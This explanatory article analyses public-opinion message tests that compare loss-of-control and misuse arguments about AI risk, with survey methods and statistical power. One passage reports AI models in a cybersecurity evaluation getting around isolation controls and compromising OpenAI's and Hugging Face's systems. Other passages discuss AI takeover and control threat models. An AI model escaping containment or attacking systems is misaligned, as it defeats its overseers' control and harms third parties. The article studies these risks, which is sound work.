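# Loss-of-control and misuse arguments about AI risk: what head-to-head message tests show

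## The two arguments and how message tests compare them

People who warn the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to use one of two arguments. One is that AI systems may slip out of human control and do great harm that nobody intended. The other is that terrorists, criminals or hostile states may use AI to do great harm on purpose. Campaigners, pollsters and researchers have tried to find out which argument alarms people more, and which does more to make them want regulation. Their methods range from national polls to small groups of voters who use dials to record their reactions. These tests measure how people respond to the arguments, not whether the arguments are true.

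The loss-of-control argument is that AI systems may pursue goals of their own and harm people without anyone intending it. As *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents it, humans will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. These systems will be competent enough to gain power, so the future will be shaped by their goals rather than ours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios are more likely if systems are "misaligned", meaning that their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. The worry goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Some experts find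 human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The misuse argument is that people may use AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons. AI would supply expertise that an attacker lacks. According to the same report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop an attacker.

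An invented loss-of-control message might run:

> AI companies are building machines that make and carry out their own plans. Nobody knows how to make sure such a machine's goals match ours. One that outsmarts us could escape our control, and millions could die without anyone intending it.

And an invented misuse message:

> AI companies are building machines that know more biology than most scientists. Nobody knows how to make sure only decent people use them. A terrorist group could use one to make a new plague and kill millions of people.

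The two messages open the same way and describe the same death toll, but differ in whether anyone wants the deaths. Messages in actual tests are seldom matched this closely, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Cases that fall between the two

Asking who intends the harm sorts most messages quickly, but it sorts a few cases badly.

When an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) hacks a company, the case can have features of both loss of control and misuse. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI describes these actions as at odds with the goals of the models' assigned tasks. Forlini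 (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote of agents that had escaped the company's control. The case belongs with loss of control because nobody intended the harm. But the harm was a cyberattack, a standard example of misuse, and people had set up the evaluation and run the models with reduced safeguards. The incident also falls well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, under which control would be more or less permanently lost.

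A coup is harder to classify. Suppose the leaders of an AI company, or a president and a few generals, use AI systems loyal only to them to seize a country. This counts as misuse because people intend it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat it that way in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at virtually all intellectual work. Their "misuse catastrophe" includes any outcome in which the people who control AGI subjugate everyone else. But the events are nearly the same as in an AI takeover. Very powerful AI seizes power, and the only difference is whom it does so for. The plotters also look little like the villain of an ordinary misuse message, since they have lawful access to the AI and may believe they are doing good. Grace and Young describe a broader version, "human non-alignment", in which people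 who get along politically today might, with vastly more power, choose futures that everyone else would regard as a catastrophe.

Then there is the engineered pathogen that kills everybody. If a person makes it with AI's help, this is misuse, and Grace and Young cover it under "catastrophic tools": AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and widens access to them. The outcome, though, is extinction, which loss-of-control messages threaten too. "Existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and either argument can end there. A poll question that sets "human extinction" against "biological weapons" therefore pits an outcome against a means. A respondent who fears an extinction-level bioweapon has no right answer to give. (An AI system with goals of its own could, for that matter, release the same pathogen.)

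Loss-of-control scenarios can also involve human intent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Another of its scenarios is a slow drift, with no attacker or escape, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence and people passively give up control.

### Culprits and remedies

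A warning about AI also implies who is to blame for the harm. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how humanlike descriptions of AI affect readers, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by their responsibility for AI-related harm. A misuse message puts the blame on the user, while a loss-of-control message puts it on the system or the company that built it. If people blame the system, they may hold the company less responsible, so a campaigner who wants pressure on companies probably has to name them in either kind of message.

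The remedies differ as well. Against AI-assisted biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report* lists models that refuse harmful requests, training data without pathogen information, and restricted access to high-risk tools. It also lists checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance, broad-spectrum antivirals, and measures to reduce indoor transmission of disease. About half of these measures don't involve AI companies. A reader fully convinced by the misuse argument could support tighter rules for DNA suppliers without supporting restrictions on AI development.

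Loss of control calls for a different remedy. The same report names three conditions for it: systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A remedy has to address at least one of these, by limiting the systems' capabilities, getting their goals right, or restricting what they can reach.

The remedies for loss of control and misuse may partly conflict. Alignment research tries to make AI do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse depends on some success at this, because nobody can carry out a plan with an AI that ignores instructions. One example is "corrigibility", which means accepting correction from outside. If people can correct an AI's goals, they can also replace them with worse ones. They suggest that making AI less autonomous similarly lowers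 the risk from misaligned goals but raises the risk of misuse, since a less autonomous system cannot resist a malicious user. They concede that all this is speculative, and they do not think every safety measure has this problem. They favor robustness (stable behavior under hostile or unfamiliar inputs), control methods and, above all, good governance.

The coup case further complicates the message writer's task. An obvious lesson of the terrorist story is to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, but someone worried about coups sees that concentration of control as the danger.

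### Four kinds of study

In a randomized message test, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages. One group might read a loss-of-control message, another a misuse message and a control group neither, before all of them answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the text. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) uses this method on a related subject. Its respondents read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approval or bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, some had AI doing it and explained the benefits, and some added a problem to those benefits, such as the difficulty of contesting an AI's decision. The study then measured respondents' sense of control, their trust in government and their willingness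 to hand such tasks to AI. Unlike the other designs, a randomized message test measures persuasion, but only by the texts that respondents read and usually within minutes of reading.

A ranking exercise asks respondents to compare messages. In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, they repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets, and analysts turn the picks into scores. This is an efficient way to narrow down a long list of messages, but the scores are relative. One message will rank first even if none would change anyone's mind, and a message's rank depends on which others are tested. Respondents may also pick a message because they already agreed with it, in which case it didn't change their minds.

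In a forced-choice question, respondents must say which of two dangers concerns them more. With a good national sample, their answers give a fair picture of existing opinion. They don't show how strong the concern is, because a person terrified of both dangers and a person mildly bothered by both can choose the same answer. They also cannot show how much a message would add. If most people already worry about terrorists with AI, another warning about terrorists may add little to their concern. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. For example, respondents who answered a question about AI "acting alone" before July 2026 had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

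In a focus group, a moderator talks with a handful of people and listens to their reactions. Some groups include a dial test, in which participants turn a dial to show approval or disapproval while they hear a script. Focus groups are useful for finding out why a phrase fails, which word people stumble over, or what film a scenario reminds them of. They are a poor way to measure how common a reaction is, because the groups are small and participants hear one another's opinions, so a single confident skeptic can influence the whole discussion.

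### What the studies measure

Whether one argument "works better" than the other depends on the outcome measured. One outcome is perceived risk, or how dangerous people think AI is, which includes both how likely they think a harm is and how severe they think it would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios, including misuse, accidents and existential catastrophe, and asked separately about the likelihood and impact of each. An audience may well consider an AI takeover worse than a terrorist attack but much less likely, and a single question about "concern" would blend those two judgments.

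Support for regulation is a separate outcome. The same survey asked whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should manage the risks. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses US survey data from 2023, likewise treats perceived risk, trust, and support for soft or strong regulation as separate. The distinction matters because a person who is frightened of AI but thinks officials are useless may not want a new agency. Dreksler and colleagues find general support for AI governance, but low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would do the governing. At least in principle, a misuse message has a particular weakness in winning support for regulation, since people can reply that terrorists do not obey laws.

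A third outcome, and the easiest to collect, is how compelling people say a message is. This rating is a judgment about the message and need not match any change in the person who gives it. Someone can think a warning is well written without changing their mind, or dismiss it as far-fetched and still worry about it. Dreksler and colleagues point out that thinking, feeling and acting differ, and that the vast majority of survey questions about AI are about what people think.

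A head-to-head test measures both arguments in the same sample, at the same time, with the same questions. Otherwise, a gap between two percentages may come mostly from differences in timing or wording rather than from the arguments.

### The smallest detectable difference

Even a well-designed randomized test can be too small to answer its question. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference between two groups that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, "usually" means 80% of the time (the study's "power"), using a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when no difference exists.

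For two separate groups of *n* people each, the difference between their average answers has a standard error of √(2/*n*), counted in standard deviations of the answers. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in all. Multiplying 2.80 by √(2/*n*) gives the formula:

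smallest detectable difference ≈ √(15.7 / *n*) standard deviations

On a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, which makes the result easy to translate.

| People in each group | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | On an evenly split yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| 250 | 0.25 | 13 points |
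| 500 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 4 points |

Halving the smallest difference a test can detect requires four times as many people. The formula does not cover studies in which the same respondents judge both arguments, because precision then also depends on how strongly their two answers correlate.

Comparing two warnings takes many more people than comparing either one with no message. Suppose a loss-of-control message raises worry by 0.3 standard deviations over a control group and a misuse message raises it by 0.2. About 400 people per group are enough to detect both effects, but detecting the 0.1 difference between the messages takes about 1,570 per group. A researcher with 400 per group would miss that difference about 70% of the time, and might then mistakenly conclude that the arguments work equally well.

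## AI Impacts: ten arguments and a stated chance of catastrophe

The nearest thing to a randomized head-to-head test of perceived risk is a small online survey of Americans from 2024. Grace and Young had compiled ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and they were curious whether the ones they found least compelling would also fail to persuade the public. They published the results on September 4, 2024, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts is a research group that also runs a large recurring survey of AI researchers.)

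The researchers describe the project as a "small and scrappy poll", run for their own understanding and without careful analysis or error checking. The first results confused them, so they ended up running four rounds, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main one. In a reply to a reader of the AI Impacts blog, one of the researchers recalled that they recruited participants through Positly, a service for online studies, and that the only requirement was probably being in America. The sample may therefore differ from the US population in age, education or politics.

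Each respondent went through the same steps:

1. They stated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%.
2. They read one of eleven arguments, either one of the ten from the list or a placebo.
3. They answered whether they understood the argument and what they thought of it, then rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
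4. They stated the chance of catastrophe again.

The placebo had the same introduction as the real arguments, which presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The rest was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Asking the same person before and after reading an argument removes a lot of noise, because a reader who started at 80% doesn't make the argument look strong. AI Impacts doesn't describe how it decided who saw which argument. The calculations below rely on random assignment, which is the natural assumption for an online survey with a placebo.

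### Which arguments count as misuse

Six of the ten arguments bear on the comparison between misuse and loss of control.

| Argument | The reasoning in short | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about the future they want, which most others may find catastrophic | People whose values differ |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of dangerous non-AI technologies and give more people access to them | Whoever uses the technologies, or an accident |
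| Loss of control via speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices about them | Nobody in particular |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours | AI systems |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build highly capable AI systems whose goals are incompatible with human welfare, and these will gain power | AI systems |
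| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over | Nobody in particular |

The top two rows are the closest the list comes to misuse, but neither is a warning about terrorists.

Of the two, human non-alignment is less like an ordinary misuse message. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a radical loss. As in the coup case, these people intend the outcome but don't think of it as harm. A respondent who found the argument persuasive might have been thinking of a tech billionaire, a foreign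 government or an opposing political party.

The catastrophic tools argument is closer to a misuse argument, since bioterrorism scenarios usually begin with wider access to dangerous technology, but its short version doesn't mention an attacker. A longer version, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, separates four lines of thought, only two of which require someone who wants to cause destruction. In one, AI gives extreme destructive power to small groups, some of which would like to destroy humanity or would risk it for other aims. In the other, AI lets very few people carry out a project like genocide, which until now has needed many helpers, most of whom would refuse. The remaining two concern discovering dangerous technologies sooner and having accidents with them. A respondent could therefore fully accept the catastrophic tools argument while picturing a laboratory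 leak rather than an attack.

The arguments about AI systems also differ in how closely they fit the loss-of-control category. The "competent non-aligned agents" argument is about loss of control in the strict sense. The "inferiority" argument requires only that people delegate to AI systems until nobody is in charge, even if the systems don't have bad goals. The argument from speed has "loss of control" in its name, though it involves neither a rogue system nor a malicious person.

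### What moved people

AI Impacts reports that in the main round, 20% of respondents gave a higher chance of catastrophe after reading their argument, 15% gave a lower one and 65% did not change their answer. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The stated chances were high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

Even the overall shift may be due to chance. With 500 people, the percentages mean that about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If each person who moved were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time.

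The arguments about human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed raised the stated chance of catastrophe most. AI Impacts groups these as normal human processes getting out of hand. The arguments about bad new agents (second species, competent non-aligned agents and inferiority) came next. The placebo finished third from the bottom, near three arguments that the two researchers had considered weak: that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, that AI will have very large impacts, and that AI will intensify harmful competition.

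The argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised AI Impacts because people often appeal to experts when they defend concern about AI. Several readers suggested that the number cited in the argument explained the result. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives 5% as an example of the probability that a typical expert puts on extinction or similar disempowerment. Someone who had just answered 24% and then learned that experts say 5% had good reason to lower their answer, so the argument may have persuaded people that the probability was lower than they first thought.

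At face value, the ranking favors arguments about misuse, or at least arguments in which people remain the main actors. One commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people* remarked that the top two arguments both rely on humans misusing AI.

### Could the ranking be luck?

Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 readers for each. By the formula for the smallest detectable difference, a comparison of two groups of 45 would usually detect only a true difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Two arguments of a few sentences each seldom differ that much in their effects.

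Hypothetically, if everyone who moved up did so by 14 percentage points and everyone who moved down did so by 10, that would produce the average rise of 1.3 points. The changes would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so one argument would have to beat another by about 4 points, three times the average effect, for a comparison to be likely to detect the difference. Real changes vary more in size, so the gap would have to be even larger.

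Most respondents also didn't change their answer. If 35% of each group did, each argument's rank depends on about 16 people. AI Impacts mentions one participant whose estimate fell from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, that one answer would lower the average by about 0.6 points, nearly half the effect the survey found for arguments in general.

Pooling the arguments makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive. About 90 people read either human non-alignment or catastrophic tools, and about 135 read one of the three arguments about new agents. Comparing these two pools would usually detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is still a large effect. If the arguments about new agents were stronger by that much, they would finish behind well under 1% of the time. The survey therefore counts against loss-of-control arguments being far better at raising the stated chance of catastrophe.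 The results are consistent with a modest advantage for misuse, a tie, or a modest advantage for loss of control.

The order is weak evidence that some arguments persuade more than others. If all five were equally persuasive, those particular two would still rank ahead of the other three one time in ten by chance. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two arguments would take about 390 people per argument, or about 4,300 for all eleven.

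An earlier, much larger experiment had the same difficulty distinguishing the effects of different arguments. For Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked about three thousand people to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays together did significantly better than the placebo but didn't differ significantly from one another. With about 600 people per essay, the test could have detected a difference of around 0.16 standard deviations. All four essays made broadly the same loss-of-control case, so their similar results don't show how that case compares with misuse. They do suggest that differences between serious arguments for AI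 risk tend to be small, in which case 45 readers per argument were unlikely to be enough to detect them.

How people entered their answers also mattered. Those who used a slider changed their answer far more often than those who used buttons, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who used buttons gave noticeably lower chances before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers seem more acceptable.

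The buttons also complicate the averages. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, so 1–5% became about 2% and 5–25% became about 11%. A person who moved from the first range to the second counted as a rise of 9 points, though their opinion might have shifted by one point or by twenty. If the three formats were equally common, only about 15 people answered about each argument in each format, and an argument that happened to get a few extra slider users would look more volatile than the rest.

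The largest swing in the survey came in early testing, when AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their stated chance of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Among those who changed their answer, a split this uneven would arise by luck only about 1% of the time, so it is better evidence than the overall rise in the main round. Forty people are far too few to show whether the misuse arguments or the loss-of-control arguments held up better against counterarguments, which would be useful to know because a campaigner's opponents will make them. One reader of the post proposed following each counterargument with a response, to see whether the direction of change would reverse again.

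### The placebo and the "compelling" ratings

The music placebo was rated the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale.

AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that real arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell the difference. A commenter offered a more charitable explanation. The claim that AI will contribute to music is well supported, so respondents asked "how compelling did you find this argument" may sensibly rate it highly as an argument about music. That is probably true of some respondents, but the ratings are still hard to interpret, because people who judged the placebo by whether its claims were believable presumably judged the other ten arguments the same way. A high rating for the catastrophic tools argument might then mean only that respondents believe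 AI speeds up technology.

The placebo did worse at changing the stated chance of catastrophe, finishing ninth of eleven. A placebo should rank near the bottom, so this gives some reason to trust changes of belief over ratings. The evidence is weak, though, because an argument ranked at random would land in the bottom three 27% of the time. Another commenter concluded that ratings of convincingness are "effectively meaningless" but that the changes in probability are likely to be meaningful. The claim about ratings has more support than the claim about probabilities, because with 16 changed answers per argument, large apparent differences between arguments can arise by chance.

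Presenting the placebo as a warning was a good choice. People who have just read a warning may raise their answer out of politeness, or because they guess that the researcher wants them to. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex experiment had this worry, since readers could easily tell the essay about simulations from the ones about AI. Here the placebo, an argument about music, had the same label as the other arguments, so politeness should have raised its score too. An argument's strength is therefore better measured by how far it beats the placebo than by how far it moves people from their first answer.

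Across the survey, ratings and changes of belief were only loosely related. The participant who dropped from 26% to 0% had rated the argument 4 out of 5, and explained that some people feel AI could turn out badly but most expect it to do good. AI Impacts found many such combinations hard to understand.

Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, though. A reader of the original list on the AI Impacts blog complained that it doesn't distinguish between showing that existential risk is possible and showing that it is likely. Someone who already puts the chance at 24% can rate an argument that it is possible as excellent and have no reason to change their estimate. The gap between ratings and beliefs matters when interpreting later message rankings, such as the one in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), where existential risk came last among the themes.

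### What "disempowered" covers

The survey's outcome question combines extinction and substantial disempowerment, which probably favors the loss-of-control arguments because their conclusions are so close to the outcome in the question. The second species argument ends with AI dominating humans, and the inferiority argument ends with humans having lost control of the future. A respondent who accepts either conclusion has a direct reason to give a higher probability.

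A respondent who accepts a misuse argument may have no reason to change their answer. If the catastrophic tools argument convinces someone that terrorists will use AI to make a plague that kills ten million people, they may be much more afraid of AI, but their answer should stay the same because the plague would leave humanity neither extinct nor disempowered. The human non-alignment argument is harder to classify, because if a small group takes over the world with AI's help, most people lose their power but humans still hold it. The question also asks whether AI technology "causes" the catastrophe, and some respondents may attribute a terrorist attack to the terrorist rather than to AI.

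If the wording does lean this way, it worked against the two misuse-like arguments, which makes their place at the top of the ranking more impressive. One reason for caution is a commenter's objection that "substantially disempowered" has no clear meaning and could describe many things that don't seem especially bad. People who took it to mean something mild, such as having less say over their own lives, could have raised their answer after almost any of the arguments. In its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts guards against this sort of confusion by having test respondents say aloud what they think each question means.

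The other possible reason is that a question about advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment may already bring an AI takeover to mind, so that people's first answers include whatever fear of takeover they have. An argument about a second species would then repeat a danger they had just taken into account, while an argument about dangerous tools or power-hungry humans would add a new one. If so, the misuse-like arguments ranked higher because they were less familiar in that setting, and respondents first asked about terrorism might have produced the opposite ranking.

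## Seismic Foundation and Blue State: existential risk against weapons of mass destruction

A larger American test, from October 2025, compared how likely different warnings about AI were to make people sign a petition or contact a local representative. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and messages about existential risk did worst. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie, reports the results and argues that campaigners should talk about harms close to everyday life.

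This result appears to favor the misuse argument, but how strongly depends on what the messages were about and what the scores measure.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on October 20 and 21, using five survey panels and demographic quotas. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, so the sample should resemble the American public more closely than the AI Impacts sample.

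Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. That makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message.

### How MaxDiff scores work

The simplest way to turn such picks into a score is to count them:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

Here are three invented messages with invented counts.

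| Invented message | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +0.20 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 600 | 1,130 | −0.15 |

A message would score +1 if everyone picked it as best every time it appeared, and −1 if everyone always picked it as worst. If people chose at random, each message would be picked as best in a quarter of its appearances and as worst in another quarter, like message B. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* does not give a formula, but it explains that a score of zero means people picked a message as best and worst almost equally often, which fits the formula used here. Many analysts instead fit a statistical model that accounts for which messages appeared together, but the ranking is usually much the same.

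Sampling error is a far smaller problem here than in the AI Impacts survey, where about 45 people read each argument. With 3,540 showings, the smallest true difference between two messages that a test would usually detect is between 0.05 on this scale, if each pick is independent of the others, and 0.09, if each respondent treats a message the same way every time. Weighting would raise both figures slightly.

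The scores are precise, but they only show how the messages compare with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the average across all 18 messages is always about zero. Some messages would score below zero even if every one of them led readers to write to Congress. The ranking therefore supports the finding that respondents liked most of the other messages better than existential risk, which is narrower than Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

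The method also leaves no control group. Each respondent sees 15 random draws of four messages, which leaves only about a 2% chance of never seeing a particular message. By the end, nearly every respondent has read nearly every message, so researchers can't compare people who read about weapons with people who didn't. Nor do researchers ask respondents for their views before and after the test.

### Weapons, extinction and who preferred which

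*From Catastrophic to Concrete* does not give the theme scores or the wording of the six relevant messages in its text. It describes the weapons messages as drawing "modest engagement". Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, which implies that weapons ranked third, behind jobs and children. Existential risk ranked sixth.

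Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. They mention that the test ran in the days before *A House of Dynamite*, a thriller about a nuclear missile heading for the United States, was released on Netflix. If security worries did raise the scores, the gap between weapons and existential risk would be narrower at a time when people were less worried.

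The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the paper attributes to "a security-oriented worldview". Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it performed worst "across all demographics" is too strong. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.

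The party difference is not quite enough reason to use weapons messages on Republicans, because the scores average zero within each group too. Suppose Trump voters and Harris voters found the weapons messages equally compelling, but Trump voters disliked the messages about inequality. The weapons messages would then win more comparisons among Trump voters and score higher there, without being any more persuasive to them.

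Rankings within small groups are also unreliable. If 18- to 24-year-olds were an eighth of the sample, there were about 130 of them, and two themes would have to differ by roughly 0.1 for their order to be reliable. The themes ranked fourth, fifth and sixth may well have been closer together than that.

### What the losing messages were about

A message can warn of extinction without mentioning AI systems that pursue their own goals. One example is "AI could end humanity", which a respondent might find uncompelling because it leaves out how that would happen. The paper uses "existential risk", "extinction narratives" and "diffuse, long-term threats" for what failed, and none of these terms requires a rogue AI. The low score is therefore evidence that warnings of extinction are unpersuasive, but it may not be evidence that warnings about loss of control are.

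The weapons theme is also ambiguous. It could include a message about a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, which is misuse, or one about an AI system that launches missiles on its own, which is closer to loss of control. The paper doesn't make this distinction when it describes a group it calls World Guardians (older, affluent, socially progressive people who follow the news closely). It lists AI decision-making in warfare, which worries 57% of them, as an example of their concern with existential risk.

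The label "loss of control" looks less hopeless with another group in the paper, the Tech-Positive Urbanites. They are educated and politically active, use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. In focus groups they placed AI within a wider story about losing control, by which they meant control over their working lives. One participant from Illinois complained about rich people and "tech bros" who see dollar signs and want to make everything AI. A campaigner could probably connect this feeling to AI systems that escape human control, but the test doesn't show whether that would work.

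### Three messages for a whole theme

Even if all six messages were on topic, three messages per theme is a small number for judging a theme. Surveying more respondents would make each message's score more precise, but it wouldn't show how another message on the same theme would do.

The mental health theme shows how much one message can affect a theme's score. One of its three messages was a one-sentence story told by someone who had found AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." This message did badly enough to account for the theme's entire negative score, since the other two averaged zero. With a different storyteller, mental health might have scored in the middle of the themes tested. The text reports no such check for existential risk.

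The clearest result the test could have produced would be all three weapons messages beating all three existential-risk messages. That would happen one time in twenty even if the theme made no difference and only the quality of individual messages mattered.

The researchers kept the messages on each theme similar in length but also varied their tactics, comparing plain warnings of risk with appeals to consensus, social proof (pointing out that other people are worried) and storytelling. With three messages per theme, there may have been only one plain warning about weapons and one about existential risk. If another existential-risk message appealed to what experts think, it may have done worse because of that appeal, as expert opinion came last among the ten arguments in the AI Impacts survey. Trippenbach and colleagues find that theme mattered more than tactic, with jobs and children doing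 well however the messages were framed. This finding supports the top of the ranking more than the order of the other four themes.

Some outside evidence supports the low rank of extinction. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized, preregistered trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in Britain in March 2026. The researchers measured 3,467 adults' willingness to act after they read about AI harms. Human extinction was the least mobilizing frame, scoring 14 out of 100. This similar result, from a stronger design in another country, makes it less likely that three badly written sentences in the American test fully explain extinction's low rank. But the frame that failed was again extinction rather than loss of control.

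The post adds that the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew around 300 people in London in February 2026. That is a small crowd, but turnout depends as much on a young organization's reach as on its message.

### Willingness to act is not perceived risk

A respondent can think AI is quite likely to cause human extinction, regard that as the worst possible outcome, and still pick the extinction message as the least likely to make them act. They may feel that a petition is too weak a response to extinction. Writing to a representative about weapons may seem more natural to them because governments already have departments that deal with weapons.

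*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, the 2024 survey with direct questions about likelihood and impact, gives reason to expect such a mismatch. US voters rated existential risks as more likely than AI experts did. They also rated misuse risks, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The estimated gap in likelihood was about twice as wide for existential risks as for misuse, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish which gap was wider. Comparing voters with experts doesn't show which danger voters fear more, but it makes it hard to conclude from a last-place message that Americans dismiss existential risk.

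The ranking may also be a poor measure of what makes people act. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the task both as finding the messages that would make people most likely to act and as picking the messages respondents found most compelling. Their focus groups suggest that these differ. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Yet messages about jobs came first in a test meant to identify what drives political action. Respondents may simply have chosen the messages that seemed true to them.

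Observed behavior would be stronger evidence than stated intentions, and the paper does include data on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk, and barely rose around the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose again, though by less than in May 2023, in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. The paper shows no comparable series for AI and weapons, so the search data don't help decide between the two themes.

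### Does the psychological explanation fit both themes?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail, in addition to the influence of Hollywood. People avoid thinking about their own death. They are bad at imagining exponential growth, so they underestimate how fast AI could become dangerous. They also attend to and remember information better when it concerns themselves, but extinction has no personal reference point.

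If readers turned away from thoughts of dying, as the first explanation holds, the weapons messages should have finished near the bottom too. A nuclear strike or an engineered plague also brings death to mind, probably more vividly than a distant superintelligence does. Some of the messages about children should have done poorly for the same reason, but the children's messages were among the most successful. When focus groups discussed that theme, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide.

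One could rescue the explanation with the theory behind it, terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by holding on to their group and its values. In experiments, people reminded of death have judged those who violate these values more harshly. A weapons message may give people a violator to condemn, such as a terrorist or a hostile state, and a country to defend, while extinction by AI gives them neither, at least if nobody intended it. This would fit the weapons theme's appeal to Trump voters, but it differs from the claim that people avoid the subject. If it is right, an extinction message with a human villain should also do better than one without, but this test can't show whether it does.

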